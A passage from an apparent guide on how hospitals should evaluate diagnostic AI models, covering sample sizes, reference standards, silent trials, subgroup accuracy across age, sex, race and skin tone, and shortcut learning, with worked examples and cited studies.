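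The number of patients depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is p and the test includes n patients with the disease, the measured sensitivity has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. Setting that distance equal to the margin d and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138.3, so the test needs 139 patients with the disease. If 10% of eligible patients have it, the hospital must enrol about 1,390. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, which agrees with the figure of 139.

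The total number of patients can be misleading when the disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, 1,390 patients include only 14 with the disease, and the margin on sensitivity grows to 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 13,900 patients. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients at any prevalence. Using the formula also requires guessing the sensitivity in advance. If it turns out to be 73%, as it did for Lee and colleagues' kidney-injury network at its second Korean hospital, 139 cases give a margin of 7 points.

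Suppose the hospital enrols its 1,390 patients and the model has the expected sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The model flags 125 of the 139 patients with the disease and misses 14. It also flags 250 of the 1,251 patients without it.

### Establishing the true diagnosis

The accuracy of those counts depends on the reference standard. Van Calster and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A deep-learning model had called half of the X-rays positive, so doubtful cases were probably more common than in routine practice. If a single radiologist sets the standard, some of the model's apparent errors will be cases on which radiologists disagree. Several readers who settle their disagreements without seeing the model's output provide a better standard.

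Because good reference standards are expensive, hospitals are tempted to use them on only some patients. If the hospital in the example used one only on the 375 flagged patients, it would count the 14 missed cases as healthy and report a sensitivity of 100%.

Partial checking had a large effect in a test of a Google model on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), a panel of retinal specialists reviewed mainly the images on which the model and the local grader disagreed. By this measure, the model had a sensitivity of 96.8% for moderate or worse disease, compared with 73.4% for the graders.

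The panel also reviewed a random 5% of the images on which the model and grader agreed, and differed from their shared answer 3.8% of the time. When the researchers extrapolated this to all the images that the panel had not reviewed, sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2% for the model, and to 61.1% for the graders. Most people in a screening programme do not have serious retinopathy, so even a small error rate among apparently healthy images can mean many missed cases. The model's sensitivity was still much higher than the graders', but a clinic relying on the first figure would expect the model to miss about 3 of every 100 images with disease, while the adjusted figure implies about 14.

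A hospital that can't check everyone can check all the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. If the hospital in the example checked one in five of its 1,015 unflagged patients, it would expect to find about three missed cases, and would multiply that number by five to estimate the total missed. The resulting sensitivity would be imprecise, but much closer to the truth than the 100% it would get from checking only flagged patients.

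### Running the model beside normal care

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model receives live data and stores its output where nobody treating the patients can see it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines the method as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care or the running of the institution.

Old records can't fully replace a silent trial, because someone has already retrieved and tidied them, and they may include a blood result that arrived two hours after the model would have run. A silent trial measures how often an input is missing, how long the score takes and how many flags the model produces. If the 1,390 patients in the example arrived over six months, the model would produce about two flags a day, and the department could decide whether it has the staff to follow them up. The signs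 of failure at this stage are eligible patients with no score, or with a score that came after the clinician had acted.

Hiding the model's output from clinicians also keeps it from biasing the accuracy figures. Clinicians who see a flag may order more tests for that patient and so find disease they would have missed in an unflagged patient. They may also treat the patient early and prevent the outcome the model predicted.

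*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model in the trial predicts how long children will stay on the hospital's heart wards, but a diagnostic model can be tested the same way. The software made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays month by month. Monthly results can reveal a problem, such as a failed data feed, that a six-month average would hide.

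*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports an NHS trial in which staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards. They used the findings to choose the system's settings and to prepare the safety case under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation deploys health software. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the United States usually qualify for expedited ethics review, but the review board must also assess whether the software counts as a medical device.

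Hospitals have no formal guidance on silent trials, which vary widely in terminology and reporting, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review. CANAIRI, a collaboration that McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) present in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, is developing such guidance. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory for adopting AI tools in medicine, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

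Suppliers rarely have prospective evidence to offer instead. HealthDay (2026) reported that Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial. That figure probably misses some silent trials, since hospitals may run them without registering them, but a buyer should not assume that anyone has tested the product prospectively.

### Unusable inputs, and the Thai clinics

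A model gives no diagnosis when a photograph is too blurred for it to read, and many studies leave such cases out. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the model, the grader or both judged them ungradable, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's performance. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) recruited consecutive patients from a Spanish hospital's screening programme but kept only the gradable images. This reduced the sample only slightly, from 3,270 patients to 3,189, in a programme where trained nurses took every picture with the same type of camera.

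Other clinics have far more unusable photographs. In an American study of retinal screening reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

Suppose 15% of the patients in the example had unreadable images, and that these were equally common among the sick and the well. The accuracy that patients experience then depends on what the clinic does with them:

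| Unreadable cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 90% | 80% | 319 |
| The clinic sends them home | 76% | 83% | 319 |
| The clinic refers them all | 91% | 68% | 528 |

A published sensitivity of 90% is compatible with any of these rows. The hospital should therefore include the number of unusable inputs among its results and calculate accuracy under the rule it will follow in practice.

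Google's retinal system followed the third rule when it was deployed in Thai clinics. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics. Clinics had previously sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

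However, its designers had set it to reject poor images, and it rejected more than a fifth of all the images it received, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

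The 2019 test on stored photographs could not have shown most of this. It did show that many images were ungradable, but no patient had to travel because of an ungradable image or wait for an upload. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede describes how the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient whose image was ungradable.

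The system remained accurate in a prospective study at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients and found a sensitivity of 91.4% (95% interval 87.1% to 95.0%) and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening disease. Retina specialists who read the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. These figures cannot be compared with those from 2019, when the target was moderate or worse disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of ungradable images or poor eyesight, and a health service would need to plan its appointments around that figure.

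### Reporting the results

For the hospital with 1,390 patients, with every image readable, the main results would be:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 125 of 139, or 90% | 85% to 95% |
| Specificity | 1,001 of 1,251, or 80% | 78% to 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 125 of 375, or 33% | 29% to 38% |
| Net benefit at a 10% decision threshold | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.09 |

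The hospital should also report AUC, which it can calculate only from the individual scores. An AUC of 0.92 from this many patients would have a margin of error of about 0.03. If some patients contribute several images, the analysis must treat each patient as one unit, because two pictures of the same eye are not independent evidence. Confidence intervals that are surprisingly narrow for the number of patients are a sign that the analysis treated images from the same patient as independent.

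Two of every three flagged patients in the table do not have the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm of each error, and net benefit combines the errors using the decision threshold t that the clinicians chose at the start:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is one ninth, so nine false alarms offset one detected case. The calculation is 125/1,390 − (250/1,390) × 1/9 = 0.090 − 0.020 = 0.07. The model is worth as much as one that finds 7 cases in every 100 patients with no false alarms.

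To interpret the model's net benefit of 0.07, the hospital needs to compare it with the net benefit of scanning nobody and of scanning everybody. Scanning nobody has a net benefit of zero. Scanning everybody finds all 139 cases but results in 1,251 unnecessary scans, so its net benefit is also zero (139 − 1,251/9 = 0). The model is clearly better than both policies here.

The model helps only when the risk at which clinicians would order a scan lies between 1.4% and 33%. Flagged patients have an average risk of 33%, so clinicians who would scan only at a higher risk should not use the model. Of the 1,015 unflagged patients, 14 have the disease, a risk of 1.4%. Clinicians who think even that risk justifies a scan should scan everyone.

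If clinicians will see a probability instead of a flag, the hospital must also check calibration. The usual method is to fit a straight line between predicted and observed risk on the scale of log odds, where the odds of a risk p are p / (1 − p):

log odds of disease = a + b × (log odds predicted by the model)

The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst holds b at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means predicted risks are too high on average. If the intercept is −0.69, for example, the true odds are half the predicted odds, so patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of about 11%.

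A model's predicted risks can be right on average even when its calibration slope is wrong, so the hospital needs both measures and a plot of observed against predicted risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) reports that calibration is more likely to deteriorate in new data than the ability to rank patients. A hospital can often correct calibration with local data, without replacing the model.

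### What validation can establish

Even if all these results were good, Van Calster and colleagues would object to calling the model "validated". They argue, for three reasons, that a validation study shows only how a model performs in one place at one time.

Patients differ between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres, and every model tested had a higher AUC at the oncology centres. Measurements differ too. When 40 clinicians recorded whether patients were using hormonal therapy, the share each recorded as users ranged from about 0 to 20%, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted.

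Both also change over time. In a study of heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the EuroSCORE model predicted a 5.6% death rate at the start, when the observed rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the observed rate was 2.8%. Its AUC showed no systematic decline over those years.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should test a model locally before each deployment and regularly afterwards, and that this should replace external validation as the standard. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Some models also use information about how a hospital operates, and these should not be expected to transfer to other hospitals. Youssef and colleagues would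 question how a model for predicting readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

Their case for local testing is convincing, but parts of their proposal require more testing than they allow for. They suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase, but a hospital that does this needs another group of patients to test the altered model. They also expect local validation to measure clinical usefulness. A silent trial can't do this because nobody acts on the model's output. Showing whether the model improves decisions takes an interventional study, as *TRIAGE* points out.

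The larger difficulty is finding enough patients. A hospital with 500 eligible patients a year, 10% of them with the disease, would need almost three years to collect 139 cases. By then the model or the scanners may have changed. Repeating the test could easily miss a resulting 5-point fall in sensitivity, because the difference between two measured sensitivities, each from 139 cases, has a margin of error of about 7 points.

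Tests at many sites also show how much performance varies between hospitals, which no single hospital can measure for itself. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new site was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89. With ranges this wide, a hospital can't rely on the average. If the range were narrow, a small hospital could reasonably give the external evidence more weight and use its own few cases to look for gross failures.

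The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before a hospital introduces a model. They differ mainly over whether external testing should keep a central role. External testing has no obvious replacement for choosing which product to test locally, or for hospitals that can't collect enough cases for a local test.

When a model does worse on outside patients, the model may be faulty, or the patients may be unlike those it learned from. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating these explanations by measuring how closely each outside patient resembles the development data. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so a larger error indicates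 a more unusual patient.

If the model will be used only at the hospitals that developed it, the researchers give more weight to outside patients who resemble the development population and check whether the loss of performance disappears. If it will be used at the outside hospital, they don't reweight the patients, because the unusual ones are part of the population it must serve. They then report performance separately for patients who resemble the development population and those who don't.

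They tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals, using a simple regression model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. Each hospital in turn served as the outside site. The model performed worse on the outside patients at four of the five hospitals, and reweighting reduced or removed the gap at three of those four. Without reweighting, the model did markedly worse on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones at every hospital.

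Part of that last difference may come from the measure. Azizmalayeri and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. The score tends to rise when deaths are more common. A model that gave everyone the correct average risk would score 0.032 where 3.3% of patients die and 0.062 where 6.6% do, although it cannot separate patients by risk in either group. If the unfamiliar patients were also sicker, the model's scores on them would look worse for this reason alone.

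The method also needs many patients. The five hospitals had the most patients in a national register covering eleven years, but their reported death rates imply only about 45 to 80 deaths each. That is below the rule of thumb of 100 events, even before the researchers divided the patients into groups. Evaluating a diagnostic test presents the same problem, because a hospital needs 139 people with the disease in each group to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points in both familiar and unfamiliar patients.

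## Checking accuracy separately for groups of patients

In the worked example, the model missed 14 of the 139 patients with the disease. These 14 may be spread evenly over the hospital's patients, or most may be women, or over 80. Overall sensitivity is 90% in every case, so the hospital can find out which is true only by calculating the results for each group.

### How low a group's sensitivity can be

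Suppose 40 of the 139 patients with the disease are over 80. In the worst case, all 14 missed patients are among them. Sensitivity is then 26 out of 40, or 65%, in the over-80s and 100% in everyone else. The general formula is

lowest possible group sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / (the group's share of diseased patients)

and if the result is negative, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero.

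*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays. Across the collected studies, the program's sensitivity averaged 84%, and on average 47% of the patients were women. Sensitivity in women could therefore be as low as 66%. The lowest possible sensitivity is even lower for smaller groups. A group with 14% of the diseased patients could have a sensitivity of zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or lower. These figures are the lowest possible values, not estimates, so they don't show that the program does worse in women.

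The 47% is women's share of all patients, but for sensitivity the formula should use their share of patients with the disease. The two shares are equal only if the disease is equally common in men and women. If women made up only 30% of the patients with the disease in those tests, sensitivity for women could be as low as 47%. For accuracy, the formula should use women's share of all patients, and for specificity, their share of disease-free patients.

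### Group results for commercial products

Buyers will seldom find published results for separate groups of patients. Walston and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature from 2010 to November 2024 for tests of commercial radiology software and found 545 studies of 252 products. Of the 545, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the 545) gave both the group sizes and the product's results in each group. Those 77 studies cover 52 products, leaving 200 with no such study. Only eight studies gave both the sizes and the results for groups defined by race or ethnicity.

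Reporting has not clearly improved. The odds that a study gave results by patient group rose by about 4% per publication year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. One author did the review, so the counts may be slightly off, but a few misclassified studies would not change the overall finding.

Even when a study records which group each patient belongs to, the groups are often too small to check accuracy separately. Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis products probably too small for separate results in men and women. One had 1,232 patients and would have needed about 2,800.

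### Age, sex and race in chest X-ray models

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of group differences. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They trained one network for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random starts. They tested the networks on patients from the same collection and on five other X-ray datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

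Yang and colleagues compared how often the networks underdiagnosed patients in different groups. For three of the tasks, detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, underdiagnosis meant missing the disease. For the fourth, recognising an X-ray with no abnormal finding, it meant calling an ill patient healthy. On the Boston patients, networks trained in the standard way underdiagnosed some groups more often than others on every task. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

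Yang and colleagues suspected that the networks were using age, sex or race as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. To measure how much demographic information a network contained, they froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. Networks whose features predicted the group more accurately also tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

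As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this correlation does not prove that the networks used the information. A later study by Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared several ways of adapting one foundation model to eight diagnostic tasks. However, the version that encoded race most weakly had some of the largest differences between groups. The study measured only AUC within each group. If a model gave every Black patient a slightly lower score, their ranking relative to each other would stay the same, and so would their AUC, but more of those with disease would fall below the threshold and be missed. Yang and colleagues measured errors at a threshold, so both results can be right.

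In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could read from a model's features, and the underdiagnosis gaps between age groups shrank. Demographic information therefore seems to contribute to some gaps, and this experiment is better evidence of that than a correlation would be. But the amount of this information in a model poorly predicts the size of the gaps, so a hospital has to measure the errors in each group directly.

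### When a fair model moves to another hospital

Developers can often narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups when patients are like those in the training data. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the rate at which networks trained in the standard way missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Two other training methods closed this gap with little change in AUC. One gives extra weight to the group on which the network does worst, and the other penalises features that reveal the patient's group.

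Other methods have had smaller effects. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated and distorted the training X-rays to make demographic features harder to learn. This reduced differences in error rate between racial groups by 5% and between the sexes by 22%. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on artificial X-rays reduced the underdiagnosis gap between the best- and worst-served groups by sex and race from 26 points to 21.

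A gap between patient groups that a developer has closed on one hospital's data can reopen on another's. When Yang and colleagues tested their networks on the outside datasets, the networks with the best overall AUC in Boston were usually still the best. Fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps outside, and in three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps outside. One network trained on CheXpert, the Californian collection, called ill men and ill women healthy equally often on Californian patients. On Boston patients, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

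Two details limit what a hospital can infer from this. Only the Boston and Californian collections record race, so the findings on how racial gaps transfer come from one pair of sites. The thresholds were also set separately for each dataset, so a hospital that keeps the supplier's threshold might see different gaps, which could well be larger.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps between patient groups at outside sites than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original site. This helps a developer who has no data from the outside sites. A hospital with its own labelled cases can measure the gap directly, and a supplier's evidence of fairness at another site can't replace that measurement.

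### Why equal error rates can spoil calibration

Removing demographic information has a drawback when the disease is more common in one group than another. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 patients each, and a sign on the X-ray appears in 40% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 | 250 |
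| Sign present, disease present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sign present, no disease | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| Risk of disease if the sign is present | 50% | 17% | 36% |

A model that can distinguish the groups can give patients with the sign their correct risks, 50% in group A and 17% in group B. If the developer removes the information that distinguishes the groups, the model has to give everyone with the sign the same risk, 36%. That is too low for group A and about twice the true risk in group B.

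Suppose the hospital flags anyone with a risk above 30%. The model without group information flags everyone with the sign, so its sensitivity is 40% in both groups. The well-calibrated model flags only patients in group A, so its sensitivity in group B is zero. Unless a model is perfect or the disease is equally common in both groups, it can't have equal error rates across the groups and also give correct probabilities within each one.

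Yang and colleagues found that, among their "no finding" networks, those with smaller differences in error rate between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Error rates should take priority if clinicians will act on a flag, and calibration if they will act on the stated risk. Some demographic information is also medically relevant. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it would be worse.

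A small gap in accuracy between groups can also be misleading, because a developer can narrow it by making the model less accurate for the group it diagnosed better. The hospital should look at the sensitivity and specificity in each group as well as the differences between groups.

### Whether radiologists have the same gaps

A model that misses more disease in one group of patients may still help that group if radiologists miss even more, so gaps in a model's results need comparing with the care patients already receive. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate diagnostic labels. On 666 Californian X-rays, CheXzero's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings, and its accuracy was similar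 to or better than that of three radiologists. But how often it missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than how often the radiologists did.

The comparison by race probably depends on very few patients. About 5% of the images in the full Californian collection are of Black patients. If the test set had the same mix, it included about 36 images of Black patients, and even fewer with any one finding. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images can't support. The statistical test probably produced them by treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent observations.

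There is stronger evidence that CheXzero has its own gaps in accuracy between groups. In the much larger Boston collection, it was more likely to call ill patients healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and even more likely to do so if they were Black women. Learning without diagnostic labels did not prevent these gaps. They were smaller than a conventionally trained network's on the Boston test patients, but generally larger on the outside datasets.

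### Skin tone

In dermatology, skin colour affects the image itself, because redness and pigment look different on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review of 18 studies, found a pooled AUC of about 0.88, and accuracy tended to be higher in lighter skin. Language models may have the same weakness. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, on 324 images with biopsy results. The model's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were significantly lower in darker skin.

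Researchers usually classify skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). According to *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), the scale was meant to grade sensitivity to sunlight and does not measure skin tone. Studies also differ on which types count as darker skin. The ChatGPT-4o test used III to VI, while the 2025 review used IV to VI, so the sizes of the gaps they found between darker and lighter skin are not comparable.

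Doctors' accuracy also differs between skin tones. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, who could list up to three diagnoses for each photograph. The dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary-care physicians 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (here types V and VI). The photographs came without a medical history, so accuracy in a clinic would probably be higher. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched for all studies comparing doctors' or medical students' accuracy across skin tones and found only 16.

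Groh and colleagues then showed the physicians suggestions from a model that was about equally accurate on all skin types. The physicians' accuracy rose by more than a third in both professions. But the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin widened among the primary-care physicians, so the model's equal accuracy was not enough to give patients equal benefit.

The same experiment points to a problem with using biopsy as the reference standard. Dermatologists were less likely to recommend a biopsy for a rare skin lymphoma when the patient had dark skin. A test limited to biopsied lesions would therefore leave out more of the cases in patients with dark skin, and could overstate the model's sensitivity in that group.

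### Choosing the groups and counting the patients

The hospital should write the groups into its protocol before the test, with exact boundaries such as "aged 80 or over". Good candidates are groups that were scarce in the training population, those for which earlier studies found a gap in accuracy, and those in which the disease looks different. The hospital should check a chest X-ray model by at least sex, age and, where recorded, ethnicity, and a skin model by skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) recommends measuring skin tone directly and warns against using race as a stand-in for pigmentation.

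Equipment and circumstances can matter as much as demographics. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) compared results for 45,602 women by X-ray manufacturer, breast density, age, deprivation, ethnicity and whether it was the woman's first screen. Combined groups, such as Black women, are also worth checking if they will include enough patients to give a useful result.

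To match the precision of the main test, the hospital needs 139 patients with the disease in each group. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for smaller and larger groups when the model detects the disease in 90% of the patients who have it. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small numbers than a formula based on the standard error.

| Patients with the disease in the group | 95% interval for sensitivity | Group size needed at 10% prevalence |
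|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 200 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 500 |
| 140 | 84% to 94% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 3,000 |

Askari and Golnari calculated miss rates only for groups with at least 20 positive records, but 20 records are too few to establish much, as the first row shows. To collect 139 cases from a group that makes up 5% of patients, a hospital enrolling everyone in order of arrival would need 27,800 patients. It is quicker to complete the main test and then continue enrolling only members of that group. Staff should report these extra patients separately, because adding them to the main results would distort the overall figures.

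Detecting a difference in sensitivity between two groups takes more patients than estimating sensitivity in each. If sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, the hospital needs about 200 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the lower sensitivity is 85%, it needs about 680 in each.

### Many comparisons and small groups

The more groups a hospital compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, but this also makes real gaps harder to detect, so it is a poor choice when the concern is patient safety. It is better to choose two or three main comparisons beforehand and report the rest with their confidence intervals, as results to check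 further. If one of these shows a worrying gap, the hospital can test for it again in patients seen over the next few months.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. The breast screening study found no notable differences between the AI and human arms across its 29 groups, but 25 of those groups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Among women screened on Siemens machines, sensitivity based on 35 cases was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

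To show that two groups have similar results, the hospital should decide in advance on the largest gap it would accept, then check that the whole interval for the gap lies within that limit in both directions. This is called equivalence testing, and Askari and Golnari used it to show that two quantities were almost unrelated. Suppose the limit is 10 points and the measured gap is 2. With 139 cases in each group, the interval runs from about −5 to 9 points, which supports the claim that the groups are similar. With 35 in each, it runs from about −12 to 16, so the hospital has not shown that they are similar.

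Small groups can also produce large gaps that mean very little. In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero's results by age for 48 findings in Spanish X-rays. The largest gap was 100 points, for recognising a breathing tube in the neck. The model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube, so one of the two groups may have contained just a few people. For multiple nodules, with 102 images, the gap between the sexes was 24 points, with a published interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is far too narrow, because a comparison of about 50 women with 50 men would normally have a margin of error of 15 points or more.

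For a small group, the hospital should publish the counts ("18 of 20") alongside the percentage, and a clinician should look at each missed case. Merging small groups gives a narrower interval but can hide the result for the group that prompted the concern. Pooling data on the same group from several hospitals avoids this, provided that the hospitals define the group the same way and use the same model version and threshold.

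### When a group cannot be tested

When the hospital has not recorded the characteristic, or patients have chosen not to disclose it, Walston and colleagues suggest also testing the product on an outside dataset that includes it and has enough patients in each group. A large gap in accuracy between groups on that dataset is a reason for concern, but a small gap provides limited reassurance, because gaps change between sites and the supplier may have trained the product on the same public data.

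In other cases there are too few patients. Melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, for example, and one clinic may not see enough cases in a decade. The hospital should then ask the supplier for results in that group, including the number of cases, and look for other hospitals that can contribute patients.

If there is still no adequate evidence, the hospital has to decide whether to use the model for that group. The safest way to use it is to give flagged patients an extra check while every unflagged patient still receives the usual reading. A sick patient the model misses is then no worse off than before, as long as the clinician doesn't relax after seeing no flag. Using the model to remove unflagged patients from the queue is much harder to justify, because nobody knows how many sick people in the group the model would miss. Excluding the group, however, denies its members any benefit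 the model would have brought. Whichever it chooses, the hospital should name the untested group in the instructions for clinicians and set a date for reviewing the cases it has collected.

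## Testing whether the model detects the disease or something that accompanies it

A model can do well in a local test, overall and in every group of patients, without detecting the disease. It may be detecting a shortcut, such as the marker one hospital puts on its X-rays or the tube a doctor inserts after making the diagnosis. It will keep doing well only while the shortcut and the disease occur together.

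### Why training rewards shortcuts

The loss compares predictions only with labels, so any feature that correlates with the label helps to lower it, even if the feature is unrelated to the disease. Suppose half the images in a training set show pneumonia, and a metal marker appears on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A network that uses only the marker, predicting 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent, has an average loss of 0.33. A network that uses only the lungs, and is right 80% of the time with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, has an average loss of 0.50, so training will favour the marker. Using both usually gives a lower loss than using either alone, so training doesn't tend to discard the marker even after the network has learned to recognise pneumonia.

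Internal validation can't expose this, because the held-out images come from the same hospital and have markers in the same proportions. The network that checks for the marker would be 90% accurate on them, and a larger internal test set would only estimate that accuracy more precisely. At a hospital that puts the marker on every X-ray, the network would give all patients the same score and do no better than chance.

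Researchers also call shortcuts spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes. A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), distinguishes spurious correlations, which can exist in the data without the model using them, from shortcut learning, in which the model relies on them. Some tests can establish only that a usable cue exists, not whether the model uses it.

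### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University. They trained pneumonia networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

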